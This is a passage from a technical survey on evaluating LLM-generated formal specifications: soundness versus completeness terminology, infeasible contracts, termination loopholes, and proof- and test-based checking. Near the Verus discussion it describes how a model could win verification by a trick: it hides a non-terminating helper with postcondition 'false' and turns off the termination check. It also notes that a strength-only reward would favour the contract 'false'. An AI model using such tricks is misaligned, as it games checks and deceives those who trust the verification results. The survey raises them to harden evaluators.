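Test-based work often uses the words this way too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it "does not reject valid implementations" and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. His example is a model-written Dafny postcondition for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had labeled it strong, but the empty list always satisfies it. Lahiri calls this postcondition sound but incomplete, whereas Ye and colleagues would call it complete but unsound.

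Other papers use "correctness" instead of "soundness". *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) evaluates postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods. A set of postconditions is correct if the original method satisfies it in every test. It is complete if it is correct and also detects every mutant (a copy of the method with a deliberate defect). Detecting mutants corresponds to the strength check. Because completeness includes correctness, a complete set has passed approximate versions of both checks, and a low completeness score alone does not show which check failed.

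*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) applies "correctness" and "completeness" to each clause of a Java contract separately. A clause is incorrect if it rejects valid behavior and incomplete if it admits invalid behavior. A complete precondition therefore rejects every invalid input (P′ ⇒ P), whereas for Agarwal and colleagues a complete precondition accepts every valid input (P ⇒ P′).

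Misu and colleagues give the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The generated precondition excludes valid characters such as "+", so they call it incorrect. The postcondition covers only lowercase letters and accepts any capital letter as the result, so they call it incomplete. They use separate labels because fixing the contract means weakening the precondition but strengthening the postcondition. Both defects make the contract too weak, so both fail the strength check.

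The table below maps each set of terms to the two checks. It ignores differences in guards and treats tests and mutants as approximations of the implications. Where the program is the standard, P covers the inputs the program handles and Q allows only the output it returns. Most of these authors use one word for both clauses of a check. Agarwal and colleagues and Misu and colleagues use each word for one clause from each check, so a score that combines the clauses under a single word measures neither check.

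| Source | Strength: P ⇒ P′ | Strength: P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | Converse: P′ ⇒ P | Converse: P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | sound | sound | complete | complete |
| Wang and colleagues, relative to a reference | sound | sound | complete | complete |
| Agarwal and colleagues | complete | sound | sound | complete |
| Misu and colleagues | correct | complete | complete | correct |
| Huang and colleagues | complete | complete | sound | sound |
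| Richter and Wehrheim | complete | complete | sound | sound |
| Lahiri | complete | complete | sound | sound |
| Zhang and Zhai | not evaluated | complete, if also correct | not evaluated | correct |

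## Which defects each direction exposes

Whatever a paper calls the checks, a clause fails when it has a witness, a concrete input or input-output pair for which the implication is false. Each of the four clauses has its own kind of witness:

- P ⇒ P′ (strength): an input that the reference admits and the generated contract excludes.
- P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q (strength): an input that the reference admits, with an output that Q′ allows and Q forbids.
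- P′ ⇒ P (converse): an input that the generated contract admits and the reference excludes.
- P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ (converse): an input that the generated contract admits, with an output that Q allows and Q′ forbids.

A witness against the strength check is a case where a program can go wrong and still verify, while a witness against the converse check is a case where a correct program can fail to verify. The search examples below use the input a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 7 unless stated otherwise.

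### Weaker contracts let wrong programs verify

Suppose the generated contract keeps the reference precondition but only requires the returned i to be a valid index. The strength check fails at i = 0, where the array holds 4, and the converse check passes. A program that always returns 0 verifies against this contract, because an array that contains k is nonempty, so 0 is a valid index.

A contract can also be too weak because its precondition is too narrow. Suppose the model copies the reference postcondition exactly but adds a precondition that the array has no duplicates. The strength check fails on the input [4, 7, 7] for any output, because the reference admits this array and the generated contract excludes it. The converse check passes again.

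This contract does not constrain the output for valid inputs that contain duplicates. A program that adds up all the positions where k occurs would verify, because an array without duplicates has only one such position and the sum is the right answer. For [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, however, the program returns 1 + 2 = 3, and the array has no position 3. Verifying the caller would expose the problem, because the verifier could not prove the precondition for an array with duplicates, but an unverified caller would receive the wrong result.

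The extreme contracts fail in the same two ways. With Q′ = `true`, the strength check fails at i = 0 and at outputs the valid-index contract would have rejected, such as i = −1. With P′ = `false`, it fails at every input that contains its key. Both contracts pass the converse check, so that check alone would accept a contract that guarantees nothing.

The prompt strongly affects how often models write such contracts. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 generated Java specifications that a verifier had accepted and found that 22.7% had no postcondition, which is equivalent to a postcondition of `true`. In 1,888 cases the model had returned the method without any annotations. About a third of the accepted specifications from the SpecGen and AutoSpec pipelines lacked a postcondition, compared with only 2.6% of those generated with FormalBench's prompts. In the Verus study by Wang and colleagues,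 only 104 of 7,081 accepted artifacts had a provably false precondition or a provably true postcondition. Most of the weak contracts in that study did constrain the result, but too loosely.

### What a loose postcondition leaves out

The shortest-list function from the same study, `min_sublist`, is a good example. Its generated contract requires the minimum length but not membership in the collection S. For S = {[1, 2], [3]}, the clauses come out as follows:

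1. The preconditions are the same, so both precondition clauses hold.
2. Every shortest list in S has the minimum length, so the converse postcondition clause holds.
3. The list [9] has length 1 but is not in S, so the strength postcondition clause fails.

A program could find the shortest length in S and return a list of that many 9s. It would return [9] here and would verify for every S. The contract guarantees the length of the result but nothing about its contents.

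Tasks that ask for a best element seem prone to this defect, because the answer must come from the given collection and no other element may be better. `min_sublist` omitted the membership condition, as did the array-maximum contract of Huang and colleagues. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark study of postconditions, gives an example of the opposite omission, in which the postcondition for finding a maximum requires only that the result is in the array. A function that returns the smallest element satisfies it. Agarwal and colleagues report a harder case of the same kind, where the task is to pick four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. One model's postcondition checked that the sticks form a rectangle but omitted the ratio.

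In other cases the model writes a condition that resembles the right one. Another task in that benchmark is to split a range of integers into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex instead required that the numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct pair meets this condition, so the converse check passes. But the pair (3, 6) also meets it, even though both numbers are divisible by 3.

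### A precondition shifted by one

In Ye and colleagues' array-deletion task, the reference requires k < size. Raising that bound by one affects programs very differently from lowering it by one.

With k < size − 1, the contract excludes the last position and fails the strength check. For a one-element array, it allows no index. A program that returns the array unchanged when k is the last position, but deletes correctly everywhere else, would verify against this contract.

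With k < size + 1, the contract also admits k = 5 for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and the converse check fails. No wrong program verifies, because the contract still covers every index that the reference covers. At k = 5, however, the reference postcondition requires a four-element result in which everything before index 5 is unchanged. A four-element array cannot hold the required 5 in fifth place, so no output qualifies and even a correct program cannot verify. A contract that no program can meet is a separate kind of defect. Even with a more lenient postcondition, such as one that allowed the unchanged array at k = 5, a correct deletion function would fail to verify if it crashed on that index.

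Models make both kinds of error without being steered toward them. In one of Ye and colleagues' tasks, a function returns the k most frequent values in a list, and k may be at most the number of distinct values. o4-mini wrote "less than" instead of "at most". For the list [5], this excludes k = 1, the only allowed k that gives a non-empty result. In another task, the inputs are two lists without repeated elements, the first contained in the second. The same model wrote the precondition `true`, which admits [1, 1] and [1, 2].

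### Stronger contracts reject correct programs

The leftmost-index contract fails only the converse check, because it forbids i = 2, which the reference allows. A right-to-left scan that returns 2 therefore satisfies the reference but fails to verify against the contract.

Whether "leftmost" is too strict depends on the task. The binary-search task that Agarwal and colleagues use as an illustration asks for the leftmost position, so a postcondition that accepts any position of k is too loose. For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, it allows 3, when the answer is 1. Here the "leftmost" contract is the reference and the "any position" contract is the one being checked, so the opposite check fails.

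Overcomplicated writing can also make a postcondition too strict. On one contest problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the correct output as an elaborate union of intervals, and the resulting postcondition rejected some correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 described the same output column by column and got it right.

A stronger contract can also have a wider precondition. One example is the earlier search contract, which requires −1 for a missing key and fails the converse check at k = 5.

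A verifier can accept such contracts. If a model writes a left-to-right scan together with the leftmost-index contract, the code satisfies the contract and the proof succeeds. The contract causes harm later, when someone uses it to judge a different program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared model-written Dafny contracts for 110 programs with manual solutions and found three preconditions that were too wide and one postcondition that was too strict, all consistent with the code.

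Sometimes the defect is in the reference. For the function `min_array`, which returns the smallest element of an array, Wang and colleagues found 11 accepted artifacts from five models that all failed the same converse clause. All 11 artifacts required the result to be an element of the array, but the reference did not. After they added this condition to the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the revised reference. The eleventh failed only because the unguarded comparison of postconditions did not assume a nonempty array.

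*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Verus, reports a similar gap in a task close to the running example. The task is to return the first and last positions of a target in a sorted array. An early version of the reference accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each returned index to be either −1 or non-negative. A model that correctly included this requirement would have failed the converse check. After experts had reviewed the references, Xie and colleagues ran them on wrong outputs and found 60 loose postconditions.

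### Contracts that are wrong in both directions

A contract can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. Suppose the generated search contract has no precondition, so P′ is `true`, and allows any output i from 0 to |a|, the length of the array. Every input then has an allowed output, since even the empty array allows i = 0.

| Clause | Result |
|---|---|
| P ⇒ P′ | holds, because P′ admits everything |
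| P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | fails at k = 7, i = 0 |
| P′ ⇒ P | fails at k = 5, which does not occur in [4, 7, 7] |
| P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ | holds, because every position of k lies between 0 and \|a\| |

The program that always returns 0 verifies against this contract but is wrong. A program that returns a position of k when there is one and −1 otherwise satisfies the reference specification, but fails to verify because the contract forbids −1. The extra inputs do not make up for the loose postcondition, because the contract accepts wrong answers on other inputs.

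Some programs satisfy both this contract and the reference, such as a scan that returns |a| when the key is missing, but in other cases no program can satisfy both. One of Ye and colleagues' tasks is to find the smallest single-digit prime factor of a number n, returning 0 if n is 0 or has no such factor. The contract that o4-mini wrote omits the case n = 0. Every prime divides 0, so the generated postcondition allows only 2 there, while the reference allows only 0. The single input n = 0 therefore provides witnesses against both checks. Any program that verifies against the generated contract is wrong at n = 0, and every correct program fails to verify against it.

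### Why each clause needs its own result

If an evaluator reported only whether the generated contract is equivalent to the reference, the valid-index and leftmost-index contracts would get the same result, even though only the valid-index contract accepts wrong programs.

In Wang and colleagues' study, 3,765 accepted artifacts failed at least one of the four implications. Separate results divide this group into quite different cases:

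| Implications that failed | Artifacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the strength check | 599 | 15.9% |
| Only in the converse check | 1,599 | 42.5% |
| Both directions, for one half of the contract, with the other half equivalent | 571 | 15.2% |
| Other combinations | 996 | 26.5% |

These failures are unsuccessful proof attempts, so the shares do not measure confirmed defects. A failure only in the strength check suggests that the generated contract is too weak, while a failure only in the converse check is a reason to inspect the reference as well as the generated contract.

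Even when the two checks are reported separately, each result still covers the precondition and postcondition together. A failed strength check therefore doesn't show whether to loosen the precondition or tighten the postcondition. Huang and colleagues' array-maximum contract needs both repairs, because its postcondition is too weak and its precondition excludes the empty array. If only the postcondition were fixed, the check would still fail, and the result would not show the improvement.

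Misu and colleagues show the same problem with a numerical score. FormalBench's completeness rate is the share of a method's mutants that fail to verify against the contract. The case-swapping method has 33 mutants. Its generated contract has a precondition that is too narrow and a postcondition that is too loose, and it scores 0.36. An empty contract scores 0.09 and one with an exact postcondition scores 0.94, so the score ranks the contracts sensibly. But removing the faulty precondition, which is half of the repair, raises the score only to 0.39, and even this gain came from a mutant that failed because the prover could not establish a range check in the altered code. The score would therefore give a model revising its contract little signal to keep the change.

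Tests can also fail to distinguish precondition defects from postcondition defects. Wang and colleagues look for loose postconditions with tests that pair a valid input with a wrong output. A contract passes only if it admits the input and rejects the output, so a precondition that is too narrow can also cause a failure. When the researchers narrowed the preconditions of 394 contracts and left the postconditions unchanged, these tests flagged 355 of them. A report that gave only these failures would have directed people to the postconditions instead of the preconditions.

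The clauses also interact, so a repair can change which check fails. The earlier search contract, which requires k to occur exactly once and i to be its leftmost position, fails only the strength check. If the model corrects the precondition, the contract admits [4, 7, 7] for k = 7, where it forbids i = 2. It then passes the strength check but fails the converse check. The postcondition was always stricter than the reference, but the difference had no effect while the precondition limited k to one occurrence.

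Separate results for each direction can also show a model's tendencies. In Ye and colleagues' evaluation, 0.6% of o4-mini's preconditions failed the strength clause and 10.7% failed the converse clause, so its faulty preconditions were mostly too wide. Its postconditions failed about equally often in each direction, at 3.1% and 2.7%, though the evaluator reached no verdict on another 15.7% and 19.0%. Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in preconditions: among the 3,765 flagged artifacts, 51.1% failed P′ ⇒ P and 16.2% failed P ⇒ P′. Ye and colleagues prompted models to make the precondition as permissive as possible, which may explain part of the pattern in their data.

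The table below lists the search contracts and the main published examples, with a witness for every clause that fails.

| Defect in the generated contract | Clause that fails | Check failed | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: any valid index | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | strength | [4, 7, 7], k = 7, i = 0 |
| Search: array must have no duplicates | P ⇒ P′ | strength | [4, 7, 7], k = 7 |
| Search: Q′ = `true` | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | strength | [4, 7, 7], k = 7, i = −1 |
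| Search: P′ = `false` | P ⇒ P′ | strength | [4, 7, 7], k = 7 |
| Deletion: k < size − 1 | P ⇒ P′ | strength | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], k = 4 |
| `min_sublist`: result need not be in S | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | strength | {[1, 2], [3]}, output [9] |
| Search: leftmost index only | P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ | converse | [4, 7, 7], k = 7, i = 2 |
| Search: must return −1 for a missing key | P′ ⇒ P | converse | [4, 7, 7], k = 5 |
| Deletion: k < size + 1 | P′ ⇒ P | converse | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], k = 5 |
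| Search: no precondition, any i from 0 to \|a\| | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | strength | [4, 7, 7], k = 7, i = 0 |
| | P′ ⇒ P | converse | [4, 7, 7], k = 5 |
| Prime factor: n = 0 overlooked | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | strength | n = 0, output 2 |
| | P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ | converse | n = 0, output 0 |

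## Specifications that no program can satisfy

A contract that fails the converse check usually still has programs that satisfy it. The leftmost-index contract rejects a right-to-left scan but accepts a left-to-right one. The array-deletion contract with k < size + 1 has a worse problem. It admits k = 5 for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] but allows no output there, so every program fails. A contract without this problem is feasible, which means that it allows at least one output for every input it admits:

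∀x. P′(x) ⇒ ∃y. Q′(x, y).

No program that always terminates can satisfy an infeasible contract. The same is true of some feasible contracts, because no program can compute a valid output for every input, even though one exists. For example, if x is the text of a program, the postcondition "y is true exactly when x halts" allows one output for each x, but the halting problem is undecidable. Contracts for ordinary programming tasks rarely have this problem.

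### Two infeasible search contracts

The search contract can become infeasible in two simple ways. One is to keep the precondition P and replace the postcondition with `false`, which leaves no valid output for any allowed input. The other is to keep the postcondition Q and replace the precondition with P′ = `true`. For a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, this second contract still allows the outputs 1 and 2. For k = 5, it allows the input, but no output satisfies Q because the array does not contain 5.

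The precondition is easy to omit because "Return an index i such that a[i] = k" is a natural way to describe the task in English, and it doesn't mention missing keys.

Both contracts pass the strength check.

| Clause | Postcondition `false` | Precondition dropped |
|---|---|---|
| P ⇒ P′ | holds, because P′ is P | holds, because P′ admits everything |
| P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | holds, because Q′ is never true | holds, because Q′ is Q |
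| P′ ⇒ P | holds | fails at k = 5 |
| P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ | fails at k = 7, i = 1 | holds |

These specifications pass because a contradiction implies everything. The postcondition `false` creates a contradiction for every input, while dropping the precondition creates one only for inputs where k is missing. At those inputs, the contract P′ ⇒ Q′ is false for every output, so it implies whatever the reference requires there. No terminating program can satisfy these contracts, so it is vacuously true that every terminating program that does so also satisfies the reference. A training reward for strength alone would give `false` the maximum score.

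The two contracts fail different clauses of the converse check. An evaluator who looked only at postconditions would find nothing wrong with the second contract, because its postcondition is an exact copy. The precondition clause fails at k = 5, but it also fails there for the earlier, feasible contract that returns −1 for a missing key. So an evaluator can't tell from the failed clause alone that the second contract is impossible to satisfy.

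### Why the converse check guarantees feasibility

If the reference is feasible and the generated contract passes the converse check, the generated contract is feasible too. To prove this, let x be any input that the generated contract admits.

1. P′(x) is true, so the clause P′ ⇒ P gives P(x).
2. The reference is feasible, so there is an output y for which Q(x, y) is true.
3. P′(x) and Q(x, y) together give Q′(x, y), by the clause P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′.

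The generated contract therefore allows y. The choice of guard makes no difference, because both P(x) and P′(x) are known to be true by step 3. For the contract with the dropped precondition, the argument fails at step 1, since k = 5 satisfies P′ but not P. For the postcondition `false`, it fails at step 3, since Q′ is false for every y that the reference allows.

Step 2 fails if the reference is infeasible. Suppose the reference and the generated specification both mistakenly omit the precondition. Both clauses of the converse check hold, and step 1 gives P(x) for k = 5, but no y satisfies the reference there. The postcondition clause is still true because its left side is never true. The two contracts then count as equivalent, although no terminating program satisfies either.

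A reference implementation can support the assumption in step 2. Each of the 762 tasks that Wang and colleagues used comes with an implementation that Verus verifies against the reference contract. How strongly this supports the assumption depends on whether the implementation terminates.

Exchanging the contracts shows that if the generated contract is feasible and passes the strength check, the reference must also be feasible. Every feasible contract therefore fails the strength check against an infeasible reference. For example, if the search reference lacked its precondition, the correct contract (P, Q) would fail the clause P ⇒ P′ at k = 5. When several models fail at the same input, it is worth checking whether the reference allows any output there.

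### Miracles in refinement theory

Computer scientists studied impossible specifications long before models wrote any. In 1974, Dijkstra, in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs*, defined the weakest precondition wp(S, R) of a program S and a postcondition R. It is true in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to terminate with R true. One of its basic properties is

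wp(S, `false`) = `false`,

which Dijkstra called the Law of the Excluded Miracle. It means that there is no starting state from which a program is certain to finish in a state where `false` is true. The certainty of termination matters here. Dijkstra contrasted this with Hoare's preconditions, which rule out a wrong result but still let the program run forever.

In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) extended Dijkstra's language with specifications, written [pre, post] and treated as program statements, so that a developer can refine an abstract program step by step into one that runs. They found, unexpectedly, that some of these specifications violate Dijkstra's law of the excluded miracle. They call such statements miracles and compare them to negative numbers, which also represent solutions to problems that have none in elementary arithmetic and simplify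 calculation. One miracle is [`true`, `false`], called *magic* in Morgan's later textbook. It must always terminate in a state that satisfies `false`, and no such state exists. The Verus statement `assume(false)` is also a miracle, because Verus can prove even `false` after it.

Morgan and colleagues also show how a miracle can arise by accident. Suppose a developer wants to set x to 0 and decides that the last step will copy y into x. By the rules of the calculus, the earlier step must then make y equal to 0 while changing only x. Each step of the derivation is valid, but the remaining specification is infeasible. To detect such cases, they prove that a specification is feasible exactly when its precondition implies that some final values satisfy its postcondition. This is the formula at the start of the section, in their notation.

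One of their examples specifies a search for an index i where a[i] = v, without a precondition. In their 1988 notation, an omitted precondition means "assuming it is possible", so the specification covers only arrays that contain v and is feasible. Morgan's 1990 textbook changed the convention so that an omitted precondition means `true`, which makes the same specification infeasible for any array without v. Dafny also treats a missing `requires` clause as `true`, so if a model omits the clause, its specification applies to every array, including those without v.

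The textbook's square-root example goes wrong in the same way. Dropping the upper bound on x was harmless, but if the programmer also drops the lower bound, the specification requires a real square root of −1. The refinement laws permit this step because they only require the old precondition to imply the new one. Morgan leaves feasibility checks out of the laws to reduce the number of proofs, on the grounds that infeasible specifications lead to no code, so they "lose time, but not human life." One exercise is to prove that strengthening a postcondition or weakening a precondition can never make an infeasible specification feasible. This is the contrapositive of the result about the converse check.

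In *Meanings as programs*, Meyer and Weber (2025) are more concerned about laws that refine a feasible operation into an infeasible one, and ask whether this is intentional or a mistake in the theory. Their own theory, built from elementary set theory, defines refinement and implementation separately. Under their definitions, the infeasible version refines the original but does not implement it. The strength check tests only for refinement in this sense.

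The Vienna Development Method (VDM), another approach to deriving programs from specifications, requires the specification's writer to prove that it is feasible. *The Role of Proof Obligations in Software Design* (Jones, 1985) calls this property "implementable" and gives the example of a function that finds the smallest index of an array element with a property p. The precondition is that such an element exists, and the writer must show that every array satisfying the precondition has an allowed result.

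Jones then drops the precondition and changes the postcondition so that the specification is still implementable. If no element has the property, the result may be a number larger than the array's length. In the search task, allowing i = 3 for [4, 7, 7] when k is missing would have the same effect.

### Three ways to establish feasibility

If the reference is feasible, an evaluator who already compares contracts in both directions doesn't need a separate feasibility check, because any contract that passes the converse check is also feasible. But the converse check rules out much more than infeasible contracts. It rejects the leftmost-index contract as well as `false`, so it doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to accept stricter contracts and exclude only impossible ones.

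A separate feasibility proof makes that distinction and needs no reference. For the leftmost-index contract, the proof is short because if k occurs in a, one of its positions is the leftmost. Other tasks are harder because the proof must show that an output exists for every admitted input, and the most direct way is often to construct one. For example, proving that a sorting contract is feasible requires showing that every array has a sorted rearrangement, which is close to writing a sorting function.

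One input is enough to refute feasibility if no possible output satisfies the specification for it. For k = 5 in [4, 7, 7], showing this means checking three positions, since Q excludes all others. If the output can be a list of any length, there are infinitely many candidates to rule out.

Whether a contract is feasible can also depend on the output's type, because Morgan's definition requires a final value of the declared type. For example, the contract that requires i to be −1 for a missing key is feasible if i is an integer. If a model declares i as Dafny's `nat`, the type of non-negative integers, the contract becomes infeasible for every missing key, even with the same precondition and postcondition.

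A feasibility proof also does not rule out weak contracts. The precondition `false` makes any contract feasible, even one with the postcondition `false`, because no input satisfies the precondition and so no output is required. The proof is therefore useful only alongside the strength check.

The third option is to verify an implementation. If a program C satisfies the generated contract and terminates on every input x that the contract admits, then C(x) is an allowed output for x, so the contract is feasible. This option often takes the least extra work, because a model that writes a contract usually also writes code for it. Without the precondition, a terminating search must return some value for k = 5, and the verifier will reject any value it returns.

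Wang and colleagues took accepted artifacts and changed the contracts without changing the code, which gives some idea of how often a fixed program exposes contracts that are too demanding. Of 845 attempts to weaken a precondition, 729 failed verification, as did 691 of 948 attempts to strengthen a postcondition. Different programs could presumably have satisfied many of these contracts, and some proofs may have failed because the solver stopped without an answer. A failed verification therefore doesn't show that a contract is infeasible, although verifying any terminating program against the contract would show that it is feasible.

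### The termination loophole

Under partial correctness, a program that never terminates satisfies every postcondition, including `false`. The *Termination* chapter of the guide to Gobra, a verifier for Go, illustrates this with `infiniteZero`, a function that has the postcondition `false` and loops forever. Gobra checks only partial correctness by default, so it accepts the function. It also accepts a caller that asserts the result is 1, although the function's only return statement, which is unreachable, returns 0. The caller relies on the postcondition, and `false` implies that the result is 1.

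The loophole also applies to the search contract with the dropped precondition, and the code looks much less suspicious. One example is a scan that starts again at position 0 whenever it reaches the end of the array. For the array [4, 7, 7], it returns 1 when k = 7 and loops forever when k = 5. Any value it returns is a position of k, so it satisfies the contract under partial correctness.

Morgan's reassurance that infeasible specifications lead to no code therefore depends on total correctness. With partial correctness, a verifier can accept code for such a specification even though the code hangs on some inputs. Infeasible specifications also undermine the proofs of callers, because the verifier can prove any assertion that follows a call searching for 5 in [4, 7, 7].

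If the programmer adds a `decreases` clause, Gobra checks that the function terminates. The clause names a quantity that must get smaller with each repetition and cannot do so forever. This check also catches accidental infinite loops. Gobra's binary search example mistakenly uses `lowElement = mid` instead of `lowElement = mid + 1`, so the search loops forever on the array [0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8] with the target 8. The function verifies without a `decreases` clause, but Gobra reports that it might not terminate once the clause is added. The wildcard clause `decreases _` tells Gobra to assume termination without checking it, so a function that never terminates can still verify.

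Dafny checks termination by default and can often infer the decreasing quantity. Dafny's *Termination* explains that writing `decreases *` on a loop opts out of the check. Its example is a loop that follows the Collatz rule, halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. A method that contains such a loop must also be marked `decreases *`, as must any method that calls it. The opt-out is therefore visible on the function under evaluation, even if the loop is in a helper. If neither that function nor anything it calls uses `decreases *`, acceptance by Dafny is good evidence that the contract is feasible.

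A rarer gap in Dafny involves traits, which are interfaces that classes can extend. Dafny's documentation describes attributes that let a class extend a trait from another module, but with them the termination check may miss some cases. In the documentation's example, two methods in different modules call each other forever.

Acceptance by Verus is weaker evidence that a specification is feasible. Verus requires specification functions and proof functions to terminate, but its lighter check on executable functions assumes that every called function terminates. Verus also has an attribute that turns this check off for a single function, a module or a whole package. A model could therefore put an endless loop in a helper with the postcondition `false`, turn off the check there, and call the helper from the main function. The main function would pass, and its own text would not show that the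 check was off in the helper. To infer feasibility from acceptance, an evaluator has to search the whole file for the attribute and check that every function the code calls terminates.

Lean avoids the problem differently. Its correctness theorem is about a mathematical function, which has a value for every input, so proving that this value satisfies Q′ whenever P′ holds also proves that the contract is feasible.

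### Contradictions at a single input

A reader would notice the postcondition `false` at once. The contract with the dropped precondition is harder to spot because its postcondition is correct, and a reader sees the contradiction only by considering a missing key. A contradiction can also occur on inputs that satisfy the reference precondition P. Suppose the model keeps P and writes the postcondition "i is a valid index, a[i] = k, and k occurs nowhere else in a". With k = 7, this allows i = 1 for [4, 7, 9] but no index for [4, 7, 7], because 7 occurs twice. The strength check still passes because the new postcondition implies Q.

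The usual tests for vacuous contracts don't detect infeasible ones. Wang and colleagues test whether the precondition is equivalent to `false` and whether the postcondition is equivalent to `true`. These tests catch contracts that are too weak, not ones that are too strong to implement. Even a contract with the postcondition `false` passes both tests if its precondition is satisfiable.

A test for a postcondition equivalent to `false` would catch only that extreme case, because a specification passes if even one input has an allowed output. The specification without its precondition passes because it allows the output 1 for the input [4, 7, 7] with k = 7. A specification is feasible only if every admitted input has an allowed output.

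Concrete test cases can expose these contradictions only if they include the right input. If the precondition is missing, tests that pair valid inputs with correct or wrong outputs all give the expected results, because the postcondition is still Q. The defect appears only when a test supplies a key that is not in the array and checks that the contract rejects it. The contract that forbids other occurrences of k rejects a correct output only if the array contains k more than once.

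## Deciding each direction by proof and by test

An evaluator comparing two contracts has to find out which of the four clauses hold. Each clause usually covers infinitely many inputs. A proof can show that a clause holds for all of them. Testing checks only a few inputs, but a single failing test can refute the clause.

### What a failed proof leaves open

A failed proof attempt does not settle whether a clause holds, because the implication may be false or the prover may be too weak to prove it. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation duality" for this uncertainty over whether the specification or the prover is at fault when verification fails.

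Proof attempts often seem to fail because the prover is too weak, not because the specification is wrong. Researchers used the proof assistant Rocq to write and cross-review specifications for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Six models then tried to prove that these specifications accept known correct outputs, with an average of about 756 test cases per problem. The best prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on the first test case for 75.6% of the specifications, but on every test case for only 30.5%. Some of the specifications may be wrong, but probably not two thirds of them. Newer models would presumably prove more, but a failed attempt still wouldn't show whether the specification was wrong or the prover was too weak.

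A specification can also pass a test because a proof failed. When Yang and colleagues test a specification on a wrong output, the model first judges whether the specification accepts that output. The model tries to prove acceptance only if it judges that it does, and the specification fails only if the proof succeeds. A loose specification therefore passes whenever the model misjudges it or cannot find the proof. For all six models, every generated specification that passed the correct-output tests also passed the wrong-output tests. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise, but it could also mean that the wrong-output tests were too easy to pass.

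Misu and colleagues avoid both mistakes by attempting two proofs per test, one that the contract accepts the test case and one that the contract rejects it. The test counts only if one proof succeeds. If neither succeeds within 300 seconds, the result is undecided. Sometimes both succeed, because a contract can call helper functions whose own contracts contradict each other. For contracts with such helpers, a test counts only if exactly one proof succeeds.

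### What each kind of test can witness

A test exposes a failed clause only if it contains a counterexample to that clause. A full suite therefore needs four kinds of test, one for each clause. The examples use the search task with a = [4, 7, 7].

| Test | The contract should | A failure means | Clause refuted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | admit it | precondition too narrow | P ⇒ P′ (strength) | k = 7 |
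| Wrong output for a valid input | forbid it | postcondition too loose | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q (strength) | k = 7, i = 0 |
| Invalid input | exclude it | precondition too wide | P′ ⇒ P (converse) | k = 5 |
| Correct output for a valid input | allow it | postcondition too strict | P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ (converse) | k = 7, i = 2 |

The postcondition tests are conclusive only if the generated precondition admits the input.

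A clause is much easier to evaluate on a test than in general. If x is known to be a valid input, P(x) is true, so P ⇒ P′ holds at x exactly when P′(x) is true. The other clauses simplify in the same way, so only the generated contract has to be evaluated. The reference contract is needed only to label the tests, and a trusted program or a contest judge can label them instead.

Most programming problems come with examples of inputs and correct outputs. These examples test one clause of each check. They can reveal a precondition that is too narrow or a postcondition that is too strict, but a contract whose precondition and postcondition are both `true` passes all of them. Finding contracts that accept too much requires invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which someone has to construct or collect.

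### Proof first, then tests

The evaluation program that Ye and colleagues built for their Lean benchmark tries proof before testing. For each clause, it prompts a language model to write a Lean proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the clause holds. Otherwise the program uses the task's tests, typically about 5 correct input-output pairs and 12 cases with an invalid input or a wrong output.

Substituting a test's values into the clause often leaves a statement that Lean can compute. In the array-deletion task, with a five-element array and k = 4, the narrow precondition k < size − 1 becomes 4 < 4, which is false.

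Other contracts contain a "for all" or "there exists" that Lean cannot compute directly. The program then uses property-based testing, which generates up to 1,000 values for the remaining variables and looks for a counterexample. It also runs the procedure on the negation of the clause, which is sometimes easier to settle.

There are four possible results:

- "Holds": Lean accepted a proof of the clause.
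- "Does not hold": the program found a counterexample.
- "Might hold": the tests passed, but there is no proof.
- "Unknown": neither the proof attempt nor the tests settled the matter.

Proof contributed little in their experiments, which used o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as provers, both released in the first half of 2025. Testing found 51.0% of o4-mini's specifications to be equivalent to the reference, but the better prover could prove this for only 3.7%. Every specification that a prover confirmed also passed the tests. Ye and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests without a proof, and the test result was correct each time. However, 20 correct results are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence.

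The "unknown" results occur mostly in the harder tasks. One such task is to find the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence. o4-mini wrote a postcondition that quantified over every possible list of integers, and random sampling could not settle the result. This is a natural way to write the condition, so an "unknown" result does not mean the contract is bad. Ye and colleagues observe that more capable models often write more complicated postconditions, which leads to more unknown results.

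They therefore report a range, counting unknown results first as failures and then as passes. On the harder tasks, between 38.5% and 64.2% of o4-mini's postconditions passed the strength clause. This range is too wide to settle many comparisons between models. Misu and colleagues instead leave undecided tests out of the score, which gives a single number. But if a clause is too complicated for the prover to handle, the score depends only on the few tests the prover could decide.

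### Tests from programming contests

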